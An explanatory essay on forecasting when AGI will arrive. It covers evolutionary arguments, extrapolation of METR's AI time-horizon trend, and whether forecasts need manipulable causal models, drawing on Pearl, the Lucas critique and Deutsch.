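The roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before engineers built aircraft, and human brains show that intelligence is possible. Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers went further and argued that if evolution, a blind process, could produce intelligence, engineers probably can too, and fairly soon.

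Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of this argument. The more literal version is that we could rerun evolution on computers. They count the neurons of all the world's animals, mostly insects, and estimate that simulating a billion years of their activity within a year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10^16, and another century of progress at the usual pace would have brought it only to the bottom of that range. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether this would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10^5 or 10^25. The Biological Anchors model uses an estimate of this sort as an upper limit. The looser version is that if an unguided process like evolution produced intelligence, the problem can't be extremely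 hard.

Both need the premise that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve, and our own existence is poor evidence for that. Whether human-level intelligence appears on nearly every planet with life or on only one in 10^1000, those who evolve it will find that evolution succeeded on their planet. This is a *selection effect*, because observers can only find themselves where observers arose. It doesn't weaken Moravec's point about possibility, since a brain that arose by extreme luck is still a working brain, but it does undermine the inference that such a brain is easy to find.

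Under SSA, if your reference class is intelligent beings that evolved, all of them come from planets where intelligence evolved, however rare such planets are. The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth therefore favours neither hypothesis. Features of life on Earth that observers don't need in order to exist, such as echolocation, are more informative. Suppose you think it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% of planets with observers or on all of them. Learning that bats echolocate then makes the second possibility a hundred times as likely as the first.

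SIA gives the opposite result. If intelligence evolves easily, 10^1000 times as many planets have observers as in the hard scenario, so your existence favours easy evolution by that factor. Shulman and Bostrom note that even if biologists found evidence for the hard scenario at a trillion trillion to one, a believer in SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hard scenario is false. They add that SIA doesn't favour the easiest evolution imaginable, because we evolved late and see no aliens, but biological evidence still hardly matters to a believer in SIA. They accept that such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence may seem objectionable, and they spend the rest of the paper on what SSA allows.

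### Octopuses and crows

The selection effect guarantees that each thing needed for human intelligence evolved once, among our ancestors, but not that any of it evolved again elsewhere. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use independently of us. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks, and one captive crow bent a straight wire into a hook to pull up a bucket of food. Elephants are another example. So getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal doesn't seem to require extraordinary luck.

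However, this evidence doesn't cover what came before or after that stretch. All these animals inherited their neurons from the same ancestor, and nervous systems of this kind may have evolved only once. The ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made later brains possible, much as the varied eyes of humans, octopuses and flies all depend on proteins older than any of them. Later, only one lineage reached human-level intelligence. That may mean the last stage was very hard, or that the first species to get there takes over the role and drives its rivals extinct, as humans did with the other hominids. In slides on the same question, Shulman lists three possible explanations for the clever animals: human-level intelligence evolves easily, there is a hard step between a crow or chimpanzee and a human, or the common ancestor had an unusually extensible brain that we see only because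 of the selection effect.

### Hard steps

The timing of evolution gives another clue. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will probably stay habitable for about another 1.1 billion, so intelligence arrived roughly four fifths of the way through the available time. Carter reasoned that because the speed of evolution and the lifetime of the Sun are unrelated, intelligence should typically take either much less time to evolve than the Sun allows or much more. If it typically took much less, we should have arrived early. Our late arrival fits the other case, in which intelligence evolves in time on only a few planets, including ours. Carter concluded that intelligence probably never evolves on most planets like Earth.

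Robin Hanson explains the mathematics with locks. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. We hear only about the people who succeed. In those cases, the two easy locks take about as long as usual, but the three hard ones all take similar times, perhaps a quarter of an hour each. A lock that normally takes a million years would also take about that long. About the same amount of time is left at the end of the hour.

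A *hard step* in evolution is one that would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. For n such steps in sequence, the chance of completing all of them by time t is proportional to t^n. Among planets that eventually succeed, the share that finish within the first four fifths of their habitable period is 0.8^n, which is 51% for three steps, 21% for seven and about 1% for twenty. Earth finished within that time, so there were probably only a handful of hard steps, and hundreds are practically ruled out. The steps should also be spread across Earth's history. If there were seven and the last produced human intelligence, the chance that any of the others fell within the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is less than 1%.

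This is good news for engineers who worry that many hard steps separate apes from humans. But the method limits only the number of hard steps, not how hard any one of them was. A single step between apes and humans could have been almost impossibly lucky and left the same record, just as nobody could identify the million-year lock from the successful times.

Carter's conclusion also counts against the view that intelligence evolves easily, as does Karnofsky's preferred explanation for the empty galaxy, that intelligent life is extremely rare. The case for AI can still hold if the unlikely steps came early, such as the origin of life or of complex cells, because engineers don't have to repeat them. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence rules out many ways in which intelligence could be hard to evolve, but doesn't rule out that it is exceedingly hard.

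None of this gives a date. Their version of the argument ends with engineers succeeding "before too long", which could be twenty years or two hundred. The argument can, however, reduce the probability that AGI is impossible. Davidson put that probability at 10%. If he dropped that possibility because of the evolutionary argument and rescaled the rest, his central estimate for 2036 would rise only from 8% to about 9%. Someone already nearly certain that AGI will arrive by 2100 would change their forecast even less.

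Evolution tells us even less about AI timelines now that we have direct evidence from AI systems. In 2012, octopuses and crows were a reason to expect that engineers could reproduce learning, memory and simple tool use. Forecasters can now test machines for those abilities directly. Animal intelligence doesn't rule out a single very hard step between it and human intelligence, and sceptics such as Bouchard suspect that language models lack something of that kind. The models' progress or lack of progress on longer and less familiar tasks is much better evidence about such a step than the fossil record.

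## Can a trend be extended without knowing what drives it?

Extending a trend, such as the growth of METR's time horizon, lies between counting past cases and modelling causes. It uses data about AI itself, which Davidson's isolated observer never saw, so each new measurement can change the forecast. But it doesn't explain why the horizon has grown, so a forecaster can't use it to predict what would happen if investment halved.

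### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first works out how long its tasks take people. Its current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take from about a second to more than twenty hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them, usually with the same instructions as the AI systems, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the tasks have no usable human times, so METR relies on an expert's estimate for those.

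Each AI system then attempts the tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, and β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. In a March 2026 technical note, METR (2026) gave a horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released that February. The same system has an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a person about 70 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file.

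The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long a system can work on its own. AI systems usually finish tasks much faster than people do. A system's success rate also varies across tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

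### From 16 hours to a working month

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025), the original METR paper, extended the seven-month doubling and predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month.

A working month is about 167 hours. Getting there from 16 hours takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4 doublings. How long that takes depends on which years we use to measure the doubling time. In January 2026, METR replaced its original 170 tasks with the present 228, and METR (2026) gave doubling times for both suites in its announcement:

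| Data used | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, current tasks | 16 to 167 hours, current tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 22 months (March 2028) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 15 months (July 2027) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10 months (March 2027) |

The last column is simple arithmetic, not a METR forecast. It counts from May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart.

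The choice of start date changes the forecast by a year, and we can't tell from the chart alone which date is right. Someone who starts in 2024 presumably believes that something changed around then, such as the arrival of systems trained to reason step by step, so their choice already depends on a belief about causes.

Some of the apparent speed also comes from the change of tasks. On the new suite, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These revisions made the trend line steeper, even though the systems were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

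The calculation also assumes that success half the time is enough. If we require 80%, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from twelve hours to 70 minutes. If both horizons double at the same rate, making up that difference takes another 3.4 doublings, as many as it takes to get from 16 hours to a month. METR finds the two trends very similar, but between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 the 50% horizon grew from 4.9 to 12 hours while the 80% horizon grew only from 49 to 70 minutes. The error bars are wide enough that the difference may be noise.

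A system that can do month-long tasks from METR's suite might not be able to do a month of someone's job. METR's timings are for people who are new to the problem, and its tasks have clear goals that a program can score. In follow-up work, METR found that AI agents do substantially worse when their work is judged as a whole. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer, also objects that the human testers were few and unrepresentative. If such flaws make every horizon four times too long, AI would reach month-long tasks only two doublings later, a delay of six months at the fastest rate. The flaws would matter much more if the gap between tidy tasks and real work were growing.

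### Why METR distrusts values above 16 hours

Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure contained a mistake, a penalty that made every curve too shallow. For the strongest systems, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so METR's correction reduced recent horizons by up to 20%. That is only a third of a doubling, or about a month at the 89-day rate. (The doubling times in the table predate the correction.)

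The lack of long tasks is a bigger problem. Only 31 tasks take eight hours or more, METR has timed people on just five of those, and none takes more than thirty hours. When a system solves most of the tasks, its horizon depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. METR showed this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. This improved its record but lowered its horizon from twelve hours to nine, because the curve no longer had to be shallow enough to fit failures on easy tasks. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes. METR's 95% range for Opus 4.6 is about 5 to 61 hours.

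Since May 2026, METR's chart has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. As of 6 October, the chart's log listed no later update. METR therefore can't reliably measure time horizons between 16 hours and a month, and it would need longer tasks to confirm that a system had reached a month.

Some doublings may also be harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian used results from 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each task is for AI, then compared that with how long the task takes people. Difficulty hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, but they see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep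 rising at the same rate on tasks longer than those in the suite, so the next few doublings could be unusually easy or hard.

### The Wharton curve

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the horizon might already be levelling off. They fitted an S-curve to METR's data on 15 leading systems, the latest of which was OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. An S-curve looks exponential at first, but after its *inflection point* growth slows towards a ceiling. They put the inflection point at 6 June 2025.

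An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. On METR's original tasks, the leading systems released just before and after that June had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, which implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. In December, seven weeks before the date on the paper, METR published a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same tasks, but the paper's data didn't include it. GPT-5.2 later reached 5.9 hours and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, both on the new tasks. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander lists the paper first among his examples of misidentified sigmoids.

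The paper also contains a second model, which has held up better. It treats the horizon as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and the training that teaches it to reason, each with its own S-curve. The first curve bends in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. By July, METR had warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure the strongest systems, so the predicted flattening remains largely untested.

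Ge and colleagues called exponential growth plausible, said they were not offering a rigorous forecast, and acknowledged that they had tested their curves only on the data used to fit them. Their S-curve had a much smaller average squared error than METR's exponential (27 against 340), but they conceded that the comparison was unfair because they had fitted the S-curve to minimise errors in minutes. METR had minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which gives early systems as much influence as recent ones.

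Ge and colleagues' most useful result is a proof that the product of several S-curves, each bending later than the last, grows roughly exponentially until the final one bends. A smooth exponential may therefore consist of separate breakthroughs, and it will end if they stop coming. They leave it to people who know the field to judge whether to expect another breakthrough. Alexander would use Lindy's law if nobody knew.

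### Why early data can't reveal the bend

The mathematics explains why the Wharton team could fit an S-curve so well and still be wrong about the ceiling. An S-curve with ceiling K, growth rate r and inflection point t₀ has the formula

h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Long before t₀, the S-curve is almost the same as the exponential K·e^(r(t − t₀)). The ratio of the S-curve to the exponential is exactly 1 − h/K, so when the horizon is at 5% of its ceiling, the S-curve is only 5% below the exponential.

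Suppose the horizon is five hours and is following an S-curve. It is then 5% below an exponential if the ceiling is 100 hours, and 0.5% below if the ceiling is 1,000 hours. METR (2026), in a January note on the limits of its method, gives typical error bars of about a factor of two in each direction. An S-curve falls that far below the exponential only at its inflection point, when it reaches half its ceiling. A series of measurements can reveal a bend somewhat earlier, because many of the errors affect all systems alike. But small changes in the data still lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. METR gives this as one reason for preferring an exponential to an S-curve, along with the lack of any evidence that growth in the horizon is slowing.

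Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four types of curve to the same data: an exponential, two curves that can grow faster than an exponential, and an S-curve. All four fitted about equally well. The faster of the two accelerating curves reached a one-month horizon ten months before the exponential did, and a 125-year horizon more than two and a half years before. The S-curve almost never reached either. A forecaster who picks one of these curves therefore relies mostly on what she believed before she saw the data.

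### Fifty hand-drawn futures

If the data can't choose the curve, a forecaster might as well draw it by hand. The pseudonymous blogger dynomight, in *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, did this in June 2025. He plotted METR's data, using an 80% success rate, and drew 50 curves that seemed plausible to him. He then counted how many had reached each threshold by each date:

| Horizon at 80% success | Curves that get there by 2050 | Median date | 10th to 90th percentile |
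|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 94% | 2032.3 | 2028.7 to 2039.3 |
| One year | 88% | 2034.8 | 2029.5 to 2041.4 |
| Ten years | 54% | 2037.7 | 2029.2 to 2045.0 |

The percentiles evidently exclude curves that never reach the given horizon, since 90% of all curves can't reach the ten-year horizon by 2045 if only 54% reach it by 2050. The median of 2034.8 for a one-year horizon therefore covers only the 88% of curves that reach it, and counting all fifty curves would make it somewhat later.

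Dynomight thinks formal mathematics helps when we know the rules that govern a process but their consequences are too complicated to work out in our heads, as with climate, his main example. To predict the number of countries with nuclear weapons, he would rather trust a good forecaster who notices that it rose by nine in eighty years and adjusts from there. He places the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, closer to the nuclear case because it mostly extends a single variable, the horizon. He points out that critics can find faults in the model's equations without giving any reason to think the horizon will stop growing.

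He is right that an equation adds no information about AI if the forecaster invented its inputs. But a formula has a practical advantage over a drawing, because someone can run it on the data up to 2023 and compare the result with what followed. Nobody who has seen what followed can draw fifty curves as they would have drawn them in 2023.

The drawings also depend more on theory than they seem to. At an 80% success rate, going from 70 minutes in February 2026 to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 10.7 doublings. Steady growth would get there in September 2028 at the 89-day rate and in November 2031 at the 196-day rate. Dynomight's median is about three years after the later date, so most of his curves must flatten. One reason he gives is that developers may stop increasing their spending on training, which is a claim about what drives the trend.

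### Trends that lasted and trends that broke

Simple extrapolation has sometimes been more accurate than cautious expert forecasts. Alexander gives the example of solar power, which kept growing at the same rate while the *World Energy Outlook*, an annual report, repeatedly predicted that growth was about to level off. The United Nations made a similar mistake about falling birth rates. In computing, Gordon Moore noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and he predicted that this would continue for ten years. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. Chipmakers kept roughly to that pace for decades, and computation became far cheaper. They also used Moore's forecast as a target, which helped make it come true.

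Other trends have stopped. Processor clock speed had risen along with the number of components, but it stalled in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot. The airspeed record climbed through several generations of engine, then stalled at about 3,500 km/h when ramjets reached their limit and nobody had a good enough reason to pay for something better. Policy changes can also break a trend. Alexander chose solar power and birth rates because people had predicted the end of those trends too early, so these examples don't show how often trends last. Someone could compile an equally long list of trends that people extended too far.

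Trends can also break upwards. Researchers measured the length of task that AI systems can complete half the time without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, they predicted that this 50% horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solves nearly all of the researchers' tasks, but even its lower end is above what they had expected for 2028.

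*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January update to METR's main series, forecasts that the fast growth since 2024 will slow in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning, the training method behind the recent reasoning systems, will by then take up a sizable share of spending on computation. Developers can quickly multiply a small part of their budget by ten, but not a part that is already most of it. To check this forecast, we would need to know how developers divide their computing budgets, which METR's chart doesn't show.

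## What is a manipulable causal model, and why might a forecast need one?

METR's chart can be used much like a barometer. A falling barometer warns sailors that a storm is likely, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring a storm closer, because the needle and the storm both depend on air pressure. Similarly, a steeper line on METR's chart may be a good sign that AGI is near, but it doesn't show what would speed up or delay its arrival.

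### Seeing a reading and setting it

Suppose that air pressure is low on one day in five. Storms come on 60% of those days and on 5% of the others, so they come on 16% of all days. The barometer reads low on 90% of low-pressure days and on 10% of the others. On days when it reads low, the chance of a storm is 43%. But if someone tosses a coin each day and moves the needle to "low" whenever it lands heads, the chance of a storm on the days it lands heads is 16%, the same as the overall rate.

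The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a notation for this difference:

P(storm | reading = low) = 43%

P(storm | do(reading = low)) = 16%

The word "do" means that somebody has set the reading instead of just observing it. Such a change is called an *intervention*. The philosopher James Woodward, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, gives four conditions for an intervention on X that tests whether X causes Y:

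- The intervention alone determines X, so X's usual causes no longer affect it.
- It doesn't affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
- It doesn't itself result from something that affects Y by another route.
- It leaves Y's other causes as they were, apart from any that lie between X and Y.

Someone who checks the air pressure before setting the needle breaks the third condition, and the needle would still predict storms. A doctor who hands out a useless drug breaks the second if patients recover because they expect to. If Y changes under an intervention that meets all four conditions, X is a cause of Y. People don't have to be able to carry out the intervention, so the Moon's gravity counts as a cause of the tides even though nobody can move the Moon.

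A *manipulable causal model* is a model of what produces an outcome, in which we can change one factor and compute the effect. In Pearl's version, each equation describes a separate mechanism. We represent an intervention by replacing one equation with a fixed value and leaving the others unchanged.

A good fit to past data doesn't show that a model will get interventions right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proves this with a pair of models that we can adapt to AI, using invented numbers. Let S be spending, C the number of chips and A the ability of the best AI system. One forecaster believes that

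C = 2S and A = S + 3C

Another believes that

C = 2S and A = 7S

Substituting 2S for C in the first forecaster's second equation gives A = 7S, so both models fit any past record equally well. If spending rises from 10 to 11, both predict that ability will rise from 70 to 77. But suppose a government caps chips at 20 while spending still rises to 11. The first model then predicts an ability of 71 while the second still predicts 77, and data from before the cap can't show which is right.

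### A toy model of AGI

The inputs to the following model are also invented. Suppose that AGI will arrive when *effective compute*, the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, reaches 10,000 times today's level. Hardware grows 4 times a year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so effective compute grows 12 times a year. The wait is

log 10,000 / log 12 ≈ 3.7 years

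If a government freezes hardware at today's level, only the algorithms improve, and the wait becomes

log 10,000 / log 3 ≈ 8.4 years

A freeze that lasts two years and then ends delays AGI by only about 1.1 years, because the algorithms improve ninefold in the meantime.

The figure of 10,000 is the input that a real forecaster would find hardest to defend. The table shows what happens when it changes.

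| Effective compute needed for AGI | Years without a freeze | Years with hardware frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times today's | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| 10,000 times today's | 3.7 | 8.4 |
| 1,000,000 times today's | 5.6 | 12.6 |

The dates vary a lot, but a permanent freeze multiplies the wait by about 2.3 in every row. A model can therefore be a poor guide to when AGI will arrive and still be useful for estimating how much a policy would delay it, provided the growth rates are right.

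By contrast, a forecaster who uses a base rate of 5% per calendar year for the arrival of AGI gets 23% over five years, with or without the freeze. She can lower her estimate when she hears about the freeze, but only by using a belief about causes that isn't part of the base rate.

She could instead count in units of compute, as Davidson does in one version of his prior. Suppose she spreads half of her probability evenly over the next ten factors of ten in effective compute, so that each gets 5%. Effective compute grows by 5.4 factors of ten in five years without the freeze and by 2.4 with it. Her chance of AGI within five years is therefore 27% without the freeze and 12% with it. This prior is a crude causal model because it assumes that more compute brings AGI closer and contains a quantity that someone could change, although it doesn't explain why compute would lead to AGI.

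Pearl's distinction between seeing and setting also affects how the forecaster should respond to a halt in chip purchases. If companies stopped buying chips because their newest systems had disappointed them, she would have two reasons to expect AGI later. Effective compute would grow more slowly, and the disappointment would suggest that AGI needs more of it than she had thought. A freeze imposed for unrelated reasons would give her only the first reason. But a real government would more likely impose a freeze because AI was advancing alarmingly fast. That would break Woodward's third condition, and news of the freeze would also be evidence that AGI was close.

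### Who says that a forecast needs a causal model?

The strong claim is that we should trust a forecast only if it rests on a manipulable causal model. People in online debates about AI sometimes come close to saying this, for example by calling it mysticism to extend a trend without a causal explanation. Two weaker claims are more common. One is that a causal model is the best method where we can build a good one, and the other is that we need one to predict a policy's effects.

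Alexander holds the first of these. His example in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* is an epidemic, which we can forecast if we know how fast the disease spreads, how likely patients are to be cured and how many people can still catch it. Dynomight agrees in principle, even about the spread of nuclear weapons, but warns that a model of that spread would have to include much of world politics and that one mistake could ruin the model.

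In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi quotes Tyler Cowen as saying that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling", and answers that detailed public criticism of the *AI 2027* model was itself a form of peer review. The formal modeling Cowen asks for need not be causal. Gott's rule is a formal model of waiting times, but it contains nothing that a government could change. The *AI 2027* model that dynomight examined had no separate variable for compute, so nobody could use it to calculate the effect of a hardware freeze.

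The physicist David Deutsch comes closer to the strong claim. Interviewed by Walker in *Against Bayesianism*, he distinguishes prophecy from legitimate predictions, which rest on good explanations. A good explanation is hard to change while still accounting for the facts. His example is from Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*, written when nobody knew whether there was land at the South Pole. Verne inferred that there must be a continent there without needing to count how often explorers had found land elsewhere. He reasoned that icebergs come from glaciers, that glaciers form on land, and that the southern ocean has far more icebergs than the northern one.

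Deutsch also rejects using base rates to estimate existential risks, except where a good explanation supplies the probability. But he was discussing threats to humanity, not the date of AGI. His standard isn't quite the same as requiring a manipulable causal model, because an explanation can be convincing without containing the quantities needed to calculate a date.

People who reject every forecast that lacks a causal model still have to make decisions. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project argues that nobody can avoid decisions that depend on AGI timelines. For example, someone deciding whether to go to law school has to give up a lot now for benefits that come over many years. She could look for a plan that would work reasonably well across many possible AGI arrival dates, which the project also recommends. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom)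 for AI Risk*, suggests that when there is little evidence, officials use tools that represent uncertainty without a probability. These are sensible responses to weak forecasts, but the person considering law school still has to decide which dates her plan should cover.

### A reference class or a theory

Narayanan and Kapoor don't make the strong claim either. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they write that a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic of a probability by counting past cases, deducing the number from a theory, or asking people to trust her judgement. They think the last is just guessing unless one of the others supports it. So a forecast with a good enough reference class would satisfy them without a causal model. Car insurers, for example, can tolerate risk estimates that vary by perhaps 20% depending on which past drivers they count.

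They treat asteroids as an exception among risks to humanity because forecasters can combine the first two methods. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests and some physics show how large an impact would have to be to fill the air with dust and destroy agriculture. Even this forecast, though, relies partly on extending a statistical pattern beyond the recorded sizes.

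Narayanan and Kapoor find neither a reference class nor a theory of this quality for AI. They mention models that start from the number of computations in a human brain, and call the assumptions in those models "far more tenuous" than those about asteroids. They would presumably say the same about the figure of 10,000 in the toy model.

However, their standard applies to public policy on extinction. It comes from their view that a legitimate state needs reasons it can explain to the public before it restricts people's freedom, especially when the policy is costly. They don't object to academic forecasts of extinction risk, and they think private organisations may find them helpful.

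They are also more positive about forecasts of AI milestones, because we can check those more often and learn who is good at making them. They object mainly to the definitions used in AGI forecasts. When they wrote, Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the number but thought the question, which was about graduate exams, was too easy for the answer to be of much use to policymakers. A causal model wouldn't solve that problem, since someone would still have to define the outcome it predicts.

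A reader's comment below their essay makes the weaker claim about policy, using the example of an asteroid. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, people would try to divert it. Counting those efforts lowers the probability that an asteroid will wipe us out, but it would be a mistake to conclude that nobody needs to prepare, because the probability is low only because people will. With asteroids, forecasters can leave out human action and get a clear estimate of the risk if nobody does anything. They can't do this for AI, because people build it, and companies get better at controlling their systems as part of making a useful product.

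Timeline forecasts have the same problem. Suppose a forecaster's median for AGI is 2045, but it would be 2035 if she didn't expect governments to limit computing power. An official who reads "2045" and decides that limits are unnecessary has misunderstood her. She could avoid this by giving two conditional forecasts, one with limits and one without. She could make them by judgement, but she would still need some view of how limits affect when AGI arrives.

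### Can anyone predict a discovery?

Deutsch raises a more basic objection, which he takes from the philosopher Karl Popper. The future depends on what people will discover, and nobody can know a discovery before it is made. In the interview with Walker, he imagines someone in 1900 forecasting the world's energy supply. Physicists had only recently discovered radioactivity, and nobody knew it could be used to generate power. To predict in detail how nuclear power would work, the forecaster would have had to discover it first. Even someone who somehow knew that nuclear power was coming might have predicted that there would be no global warming, because they couldn't have known that an environmental movement would oppose nuclear power.

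In a passage that Zender quotes, Deutsch goes further and says that no good explanation can predict even the probability of an outcome that depends heavily on new knowledge. If this is right, it rules out most AGI forecasts, including those based on causal models. The toy model, for example, assumes that algorithms will keep improving threefold a year, which is a prediction about future knowledge. So Popper's argument doesn't help someone who rejects base rates but accepts causal models of AI.

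The argument is sound about the content of a discovery but less convincing about its date. Someone who knows what share of open conjectures mathematicians have resolved in a typical year can reasonably expect a similar share next year, even though nobody can know the proofs in advance. She only has to assume that mathematics will carry on much as before. AGI's arrival is harder to forecast this way because it is a single case that may require an unusually difficult idea.

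The objection is more serious the more new knowledge AGI requires. One critic told Muendel, who defends Popper's argument, that engineers often know roughly what a finished product will look like before they have worked out the details. Muendel replied that this is true of the next version of a product but not of later ones. If companies can reach AGI with more chips and modest improvements to existing methods, forecasting it is like forecasting the next version. If AGI needs an idea nobody has had yet, even a good model of chip production leaves out the most important step.

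Deutsch seems to accept predictions that his principle rules out. He praises a book about whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984. Its author gave reasons why it would collapse at about that time, and Deutsch says he was only five years out. The Soviet Union finally broke up in 1991, but the prediction was still impressive. By Deutsch's principle, no good explanation could have predicted the collapse, because it involved millions of people who could have learned new things and acted on them.

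### When a policy breaks a pattern

The best argument for causal models comes from economics. In 1944 the economist Trygve Haavelmo described a driver who measures how fast a car goes at each position of the throttle. On a flat, dry road, the measurements can be very accurate, and the driver can use them to choose a speed. But they don't explain how the engine works, and they may no longer hold if part of the car changes. Haavelmo called relations that still hold after such changes more *autonomous*. In Pearl's models, each equation should be autonomous, so that we can change one without changing the others.

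Robert Lucas applied a similar idea to government policy in 1976. A well-known example is the relation between inflation and unemployment, and we can write a simple version of it as

unemployment = 5% − ½ × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose people expect inflation of 2%, and unemployment is 5% when they are right. In years when inflation happens to be 4%, unemployment is only 4%, so a government looking at the record might think it can lower unemployment by raising inflation. It raises inflation to 6%, and unemployment drops to 3%. But once workers and firms expect 6%, they build it into wages and prices, and unemployment returns to 5%. This is the *Lucas critique*: people change their behaviour when a policy changes, so relations that held under the old policy may not hold under the new one.

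The critique also applies to models that look causal. In the toy model, algorithms keep improving threefold a year after a hardware freeze. But researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so the rate might fall to twofold, and AGI would then take 13.3 years. Or companies that can't buy more chips might move money and staff into research on algorithms. If the rate rose to fourfold, AGI would take 6.6 years. The estimate of 8.4 years depends on the threefold rate, which the freeze itself may change. The forecaster would need a model of how companies and researchers respond to the freeze to make a better estimate.

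Lucas was writing about policy advice, though, and he accepted that the large economic models of his day could forecast well in the short term. Haavelmo's driver can also predict the car's speed well until something changes. Their arguments support the claim that we need a causal model to predict the effects of a new policy, but not that every trustworthy forecast needs one.

### Forecasting without causes

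Economists have also found that forecasts can do well without a theory of causes. Christopher Sims argued in 1980 that large economic models often relied on implausible assumptions about which variables affect which. He proposed *vector autoregressions*, which predict each variable from the recent values of all the variables. A small one might predict next quarter's growth, inflation and interest rates from recent values of all three, without anyone deciding beforehand which causes which. In 1986 Robert Litterman reported that five years of forecasts from such models had been about as accurate on average as those of the best-known commercial services. But economists have to add causal assumptions if they want to use these models to predict the effect of a policy.

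Michael Clements and David Hendry showed that simple methods can forecast better than causal models even after the economy changes, when we might expect causal models to have the advantage. Suppose unemployment tends towards 5%, closing half of the remaining gap each year, and a forecaster's model describes this correctly. Then something permanently raises the normal level to 8%, and she doesn't notice. Unemployment goes from 5% to 6.5%, then to 7.25% and about 7.6%. Her model keeps predicting a return towards 5%, so its forecast is too low by 1.5 points every year. A rival who always predicts that next year will be the same as this year is also wrong by 1.5 points in the first year, but then by only 0.75 and about 0.4.

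Her model still has the right mechanism, but one of its numbers is out of date. Her rival knows nothing about the mechanism, but he adapts because he starts again from the latest figure. Neither could have predicted the change. If she finds out what caused it, she can correct her model and do better than him again.

Both results count against the strong claim, and so does the barometer example. Sailors were right to trust the barometer because it had usually been accurate before, whether or not they understood the physics of storms. They did need to know that nobody had moved the needle, but that is much less causal knowledge than a model of the weather.

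These results help AGI forecasters less than economic forecasters. The rival does well because he gets a new figure every year and predicts only one year ahead. A forecaster who extends METR's trend can similarly predict next year's time horizon by giving more weight to the growth since 2024, without knowing why it sped up. But people will have to act on a forecast of AGI in 2040 before forecasters can correct it this way, and an AI system that starts to automate research could change the trend in the meantime.

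## What does weather prediction show about the need for causal models?

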